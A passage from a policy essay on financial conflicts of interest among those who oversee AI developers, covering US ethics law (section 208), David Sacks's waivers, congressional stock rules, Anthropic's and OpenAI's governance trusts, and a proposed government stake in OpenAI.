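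The evidence so far is thin. The Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading, when the prospect of new donations was near its peak. At least one prominent safety nonprofit was therefore willing to offend these donors. But the organisations most likely to speak out are those that expect the least from Anthropic's staff, so the statement is weak evidence about those that hope for a grant. METR, a leading evaluator, refuses employees' money, which shows that it considers the risk serious enough to give up a large source of income.

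Outsiders can't see when a charity decides not to write a report, so counting critical reports will miss much of the effect of donations. A better test would compare how each organisation treats different developers. Transluce received more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. If donations soften its work, it should be gentler with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's when both show the same fault. It should also be gentler with Anthropic's models than an evaluator like METR, which takes money from neither company's employees. Transluce's policy of publishing the percentages each year makes this comparison possible, but few other safety charities release the figures needed.

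## Officials, legislators and trustees with a stake

Officials depend less on the AI developers they oversee than private evaluators do, because the state pays officials and the law can give them access. An official can still own shares in a developer, be married to someone who does, or hope to work for it later. American law treats such interests more strictly in some offices than in others. A civil servant can go to prison for acting on a matter that affects her own shares, but a senator is allowed to vote on one that affects his.

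### The criminal ban and its exceptions

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials in the executive branch to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that they know would affect their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner count as the official's own, and so do those of an organisation that employs her or is negotiating to hire her. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if she broke the law wilfully. Prosecutors don't have to show that she made a bad decision or gained from it, because the offence is to act while the interest exists.

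A particular matter can be a decision about one company or a rule aimed at one industry. A ruling on OpenAI's safety plan or a testing rule for all AI developers would count, but a change in income tax would not. The president and vice president are exempt.

Suppose an official who writes testing rules owns $10 million of a developer's shares, which she bought for $500,000. Long-standing exemptions would let her keep a small holding, up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. For an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. Diversified funds don't count, so an official with $200,000 in a broad index fund can regulate AI.

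With $10 million, she has to step aside, sell or get a waiver. Stepping aside would leave her little of her job to do. If she sells, she would normally owe tax on a gain of $9.5 million, but she can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. The certificate would let her postpone the tax if she puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. At a federal rate of 23.8%, she would postpone about $2.3 million.

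A waiver lets an appointee keep her shares and do the job. The official who appointed her can grant one after judging that her interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her work. Like the Institute of Medicine's criteria for severity, this is a judgment about degree, but the person making it has usually just chosen to hire her.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, agreed to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency on condition that he could keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures. He became a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who work no more than 130 days a year. Fortune (2024) reported that he would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect them. Strict recusal would have kept him from advising on most AI matters, so the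 White House gave him waivers.

A waiver dated 5 March 2025 covered Sacks's crypto holdings. Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The letter also describes the White House's reasoning. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments, which the White House considered too little to affect his work, though it acknowledged that he could influence the value of those stakes.

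A second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies. According to the White House, he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of the holdings that could raise a concern. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that Sacks, directly or through his firm, still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. The waiver classed 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware makers, although those 438 advertised AI products or services. According to the waiver, many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but many probably would in future.

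The 99% figure therefore depends on which companies count as AI companies. An official might own $100 million of shares in AI developers and $50 million in software companies that use AI, then sell $99 million of the developer shares. He would have sold 99% of his AI holdings if only developers count, but 66% if the software companies count too.

A small remaining percentage can also be a large sum, as Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, pointed out in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025). For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million, or 760 times the $50,000 that an ordinary official may hold across an industry. A policy that raised the value of those holdings by a fifth would earn the billionaire $7.6 million. Losing $38 million might change a billionaire's life less than losing $50,000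 changes a civil servant's, which is a reason to use percentages, but the experiments on bias don't show that rich people ignore sums like this.

Critics pointed to Sacks's actions in office. He worked to remove limits on exports of American AI chips and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 of them to the United Arab Emirates, which alarmed some White House officials. He also championed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The comparison is apt in one respect, because a waiver of section 208 removes the threat of prosecution before the official acts.

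Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. His spokeswoman said the office had told him to sell stakes in some types of AI company but not others, and that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal.

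The claim about cost is plausible. Special government employees can't get certificates of divestiture, so Sacks presumably paid tax on his gains, and he gave up any later rise in the shares he sold. But selling some shares, even at a cost, doesn't remove his interest in the ones he kept. His appeal to the ethics office is weaker, because the crypto waiver states only that the White House consulted the office and stresses that the decision was the White House's own. The Lever noted that Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. Sacks also wouldn't have needed a waiver if he had no conflict of interest.

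None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. After a career investing in technology, he might oppose regulation even if he owned no shares in it. Selling all his shares might not have changed the policies, but it would have removed one reason to doubt them. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants tighter control of AI, told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgment than his conflicts of interest.

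The 130-day limit caused a separate dispute. In a September 2025 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay within it. The limit matters because temporary staff are held to looser rules on the assumption that they will serve only briefly.

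On 26 March 2026, Reuters reported that Sacks was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out, so his departure did not resolve any questions about the waivers. He still had influence as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a new role in which he could make recommendations on a wider range of subjects. In September, when he called fears about AI a "panic", CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on the technology.

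*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks industry's influence on government, reports that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. On FDA advisory committees, most voters had no financial ties, and excluding the votes of those who did seldom changed the result. The council lacks the protection of a majority without financial ties.

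Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Section 208 regulates what an official does in office, so it does not cover a colleague's political work.

### Members of Congress

Section 208 does not apply to Congress. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, members may own and trade shares in the companies they legislate on, as long as they report trades above $1,000 within 45 days and don't use confidential information. A senator with $1 million in Anthropic shares could lawfully vote against a bill requiring outside audits of Anthropic. Her constituents could look up the holding, though the public form gives only a broad range for its value.

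There is a case for not requiring legislators to recuse themselves. If a senator had to abstain on every bill that affected her investments, her voters would lose half their representation in the Senate on those bills. Her one vote among a hundred also matters less than a regulator's decision. These are not reasons to let her keep the investments, and the case is weaker for a committee chair who can keep a bill from reaching a vote.

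The Stop Insider Trading Act, a House bill introduced in January 2026, would bar members from buying shares in individual listed companies but let them keep shares they already owned. That would make it harder to profit from inside knowledge. It would do less about conflicts of interest, because a member who bought AI shares in 2025 would still gain from lenient AI laws. Requiring members to move their holdings into diversified funds would address both problems, and Congress could extend to members the tax deferral available to executive officials.

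Disclosure might work better for legislators than for doctors, since voters can punish a legislator more easily than patients can punish a doctor. But voters get that chance only every two or six years, and they have many other things to consider.

### Government testers

Many of the officials who examine advanced models work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, the AI Security Institute in Britain's technology department, or the AI Office of the European Commission. Staff at all three follow general rules for public servants that existed before these bodies did.

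| Body | Rule on shares | Who has discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A crime to act on matters affecting one's own shares above fixed limits | The agency, which can grant a waiver |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staff must declare shares whose value their post would let them advance, and obey instructions to keep, sell or manage them | The department |
| EU AI Office | Staff may not hold an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if it might impair their independence | The Commission, which judges how large is too large |

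The American rule is the most predictable because recruits can check their holdings against a published limit. The British and European rules give managers more discretion, so they can respond to unusual cases but may also be lenient with someone they badly want to hire. Britain has been strict in at least one case. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge in 2023 of the taskforce that became the institute, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

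A recruit from a developer would face a harder choice. Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic for the American center in December 2026 with $10 million in vested shares and $3 million unvested. She forfeits the unvested shares and wants to sell the rest, but the lock-up delays most of the sale into 2027. Until she has sold, section 208 bars her from testing Claude or working on any other Anthropic model, and from working on any rule that would affect the company. Federal ethics rules would also normally keep her out of matters involving her former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises her to take part.

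She could work on other developers' models in the meantime, but section 208 would apply there too if a finding would clearly affect Anthropic's value. A government that wants such recruits could ask developers to waive the lock-up for staff who leave for public service. This would let them sell their shares immediately and put little burden on the company.

People also move in the other direction. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees, and gave up that role in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the American center's predecessor. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people are as well qualified for all four positions, and nothing suggests that he favoured anyone. But an official who sees such a career can reasonably expect that developers may one day offer her a job. Section 208 applies only once she starts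 negotiating for a particular job, so it doesn't cover a general hope of getting one.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's rule that its trustees hold no stake in the company is stricter than any of these. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

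Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are among the few people with power over it who could read an alarming test result without thinking about their own savings. If a delayed release cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, its employees would together lose about $11.6 billion.

However, the founders helped choose the first trustees, so the trust is weaker on who selects the overseer. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If a majority of three of the five trustees came to trust the management too much, through friendship or because they saw only what managers showed them, their lack of shares would not help.

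Their power over a release is also indirect. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board. A release can happen in a day, and stopping one against management's wishes would take time. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and rely on their appointees to overrule the chief executive.

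The founders may also be able to dissolve the trust that supervises them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the consent of all seven cofounders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' own shares count towards that majority, their 50.1% would be enough. The unanimity requirement offers some protection, since any one founder could save the trust by refusing consent. But all seven have very large holdings, so they might all have the same reason to dissolve it.

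Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Knowing this in advance, the trustees might avoid any order likely to provoke such an alliance, and an outsider could never tell that the threat had influenced them.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The staff could have made the company worthless by leaving. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees' letter accused the board of incompetence and did not mention money,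 and a later review found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about safety. But many of the employees held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed.

Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat from a workforce with far more at stake. They have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, which is that outsiders have now had three years to think about how such a conflict might go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The founders could make this promise more credible by giving up their power to dissolve the trust.

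### OpenAI's directors

Before its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it. This test is clear but misses other interests. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, had co-founded Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents using models from OpenAI and others. A director in that position can gain or lose from OpenAI's prices and release dates without owning any of its shares. He could recuse himself from decisions about Sierra, but hardly from every decision about the models it uses.

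The restructuring gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It also gave the Foundation's safety committee authority to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial stake | None for trustees | 26% of the company |
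| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Power to stop a release | Indirect, through the board | Direct, through its safety committee |
| Main weakness | Founders may be able to dissolve it | Many of its directors also run the company's board |

The Foundation has the stronger power and the larger conflict of interest. At OpenAI's last reported valuation of $852 billion, its 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. If halting a release lowered the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $11 billion that it could otherwise give away. Its directors would lose no money personally, but a cause they care about would, as with shares pledged to charity.

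Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, and the committee has to intervene to change that decision.

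Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal form. This conclusion is hard to establish for the decisions that matter most here, because outsiders seldom learn when a board delayed or changed a model. But the financial pressure Lévesque describes is the same under all three structures, and having trustees with no financial stake doesn't reduce a company's need to raise money.

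Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Founders and shareholders could not vote away a legal requirement, as they can the present arrangements. The law would still need rules about who may sit on the committee, or a company could fill it with its own shareholders.

### The government as a shareholder

In July 2026, newspapers reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks as political pressure on the company rose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI would give between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund without using taxpayers' money. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026)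 reported that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute 5% each. VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) reported that the plan was still preliminary in October and would probably need approval from Congress.

Altman argues that the public should share in the gains from AI. His model is Alaska, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At recent valuations, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion and 5% of Anthropic $75 billion. Together, these stakes would be worth roughly $340 per American, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each person about $14. These amounts would grow if the companies did, and the shares would be most valuable to people if AI made its owners rich while reducing other people's wages. Tallinn's reason for buying AI shares follows the same logic.

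Under the plan, the government would own part of what it regulates, a problem Abdullahi (2026) raised at the time in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety order cut both companies' share prices by 5%, the fund would lose about $6 billion. Officials would not lose their own money, so section 208 would not apply, but a president who had promised voters a dividend would have a political reason to avoid the order. In October the administration's AI task force told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional", but under the plan each report could reduce the value of a fund the president is responsible for.

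One reply is that the government already profits from AI companies through tax. For every $100 of a company's taxable profit, the Treasury collects $21 in corporate tax. A 5% stake would give the government a claim on less than $4 of the remaining $79. If an interest in profits corrupts regulators, the corporate tax should have corrupted them already, and the stake would increase that interest by less than a fifth.

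The arithmetic is right, but the two interests work differently. Tax revenue arrives years later from thousands of companies, and nobody can trace a fall in it to one ruling, whereas a share price falls the same afternoon. Shares also tie the government to particular companies. If OpenAI gave 5% and a competitor gave nothing, a rule that hurt the competitor would benefit the fund. Even if all the current leaders contributed, the government would have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

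A company under political pressure that gives its regulator billions of dollars may hope for better treatment, even if it also wants to share its wealth. If that hope is part of its reason for giving, the gift meets Lessig's stricter definition of institutional corruption, which requires intended influence, although every step would be public and lawful.

Sacks opposed the government taking equity. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that he attacked a rival plan from Senator Bernie Sanders in June and warned against nationalisation. His objection fits his general dislike of state control, and also his own interests, since his firm owns shares in AI companies.

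Most of the conflict is avoidable. The fund could sell the shares over a fixed period and buy a broad index, as an official with a certificate of divestiture does. The public would keep the $43 billion but lose the chance of an enormous gain if OpenAI came to dominate the economy. If Congress thinks that chance is the fund's main purpose, it could keep the shares but give them no votes and put them under managers who have no contact with regulators. This would keep shareholders' demands from reaching regulators, but a president could still watch the share price.

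### What strict rules cost

The usual objection to strict rules is that they keep out people who understand the technology. Sacks would not have taken the job if it had required him to leave his firm, and a White House spokeswoman called his insights "an invaluable asset". The researcher who moved from Anthropic would forfeit $3 million and accept a government salary far below her old one, and many people in her position would stay in their old jobs.

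Most of that cost comes from changing jobs, though, not from ethics rules. She would lose her unvested shares and take a pay cut even if the government let her keep everything else. The rule only requires her to exchange $10 million in Anthropic shares for $10 million in other investments, with the tax postponed. She is worse off only if Anthropic's shares later outperform the rest of the market, and losing recruits who are sure of that may not hurt a regulator.

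The objection is much stronger for investments that are hard to sell. A venture capitalist with stakes in hundreds of private companies may find no buyer, or may have to sell at a large discount. On a $38 million holding, a 30% discount would cost $11.4 million. A strict rule would exclude most such people from policy jobs. They could still advise without taking part in the decision, but the government would lose their full attention and their willingness to take responsibility for what it decides.

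Nobody knows how much expertise a government would lose overall, because nobody has counted the people who declined posts at these institutes or asked them why. A government could find out cheaply by recording the reason whenever a candidate turns down an offer. If most cited the forced sale, it could pay for faster and better tax relief, or compensate recruits for the discount on private holdings. That would cost $11.4 million a person, which is a lot for one adviser but little compared with the sums that one decision on chip exports or model releases can move. If most cited the salary, relaxing the ethics rules would not help recruit them.
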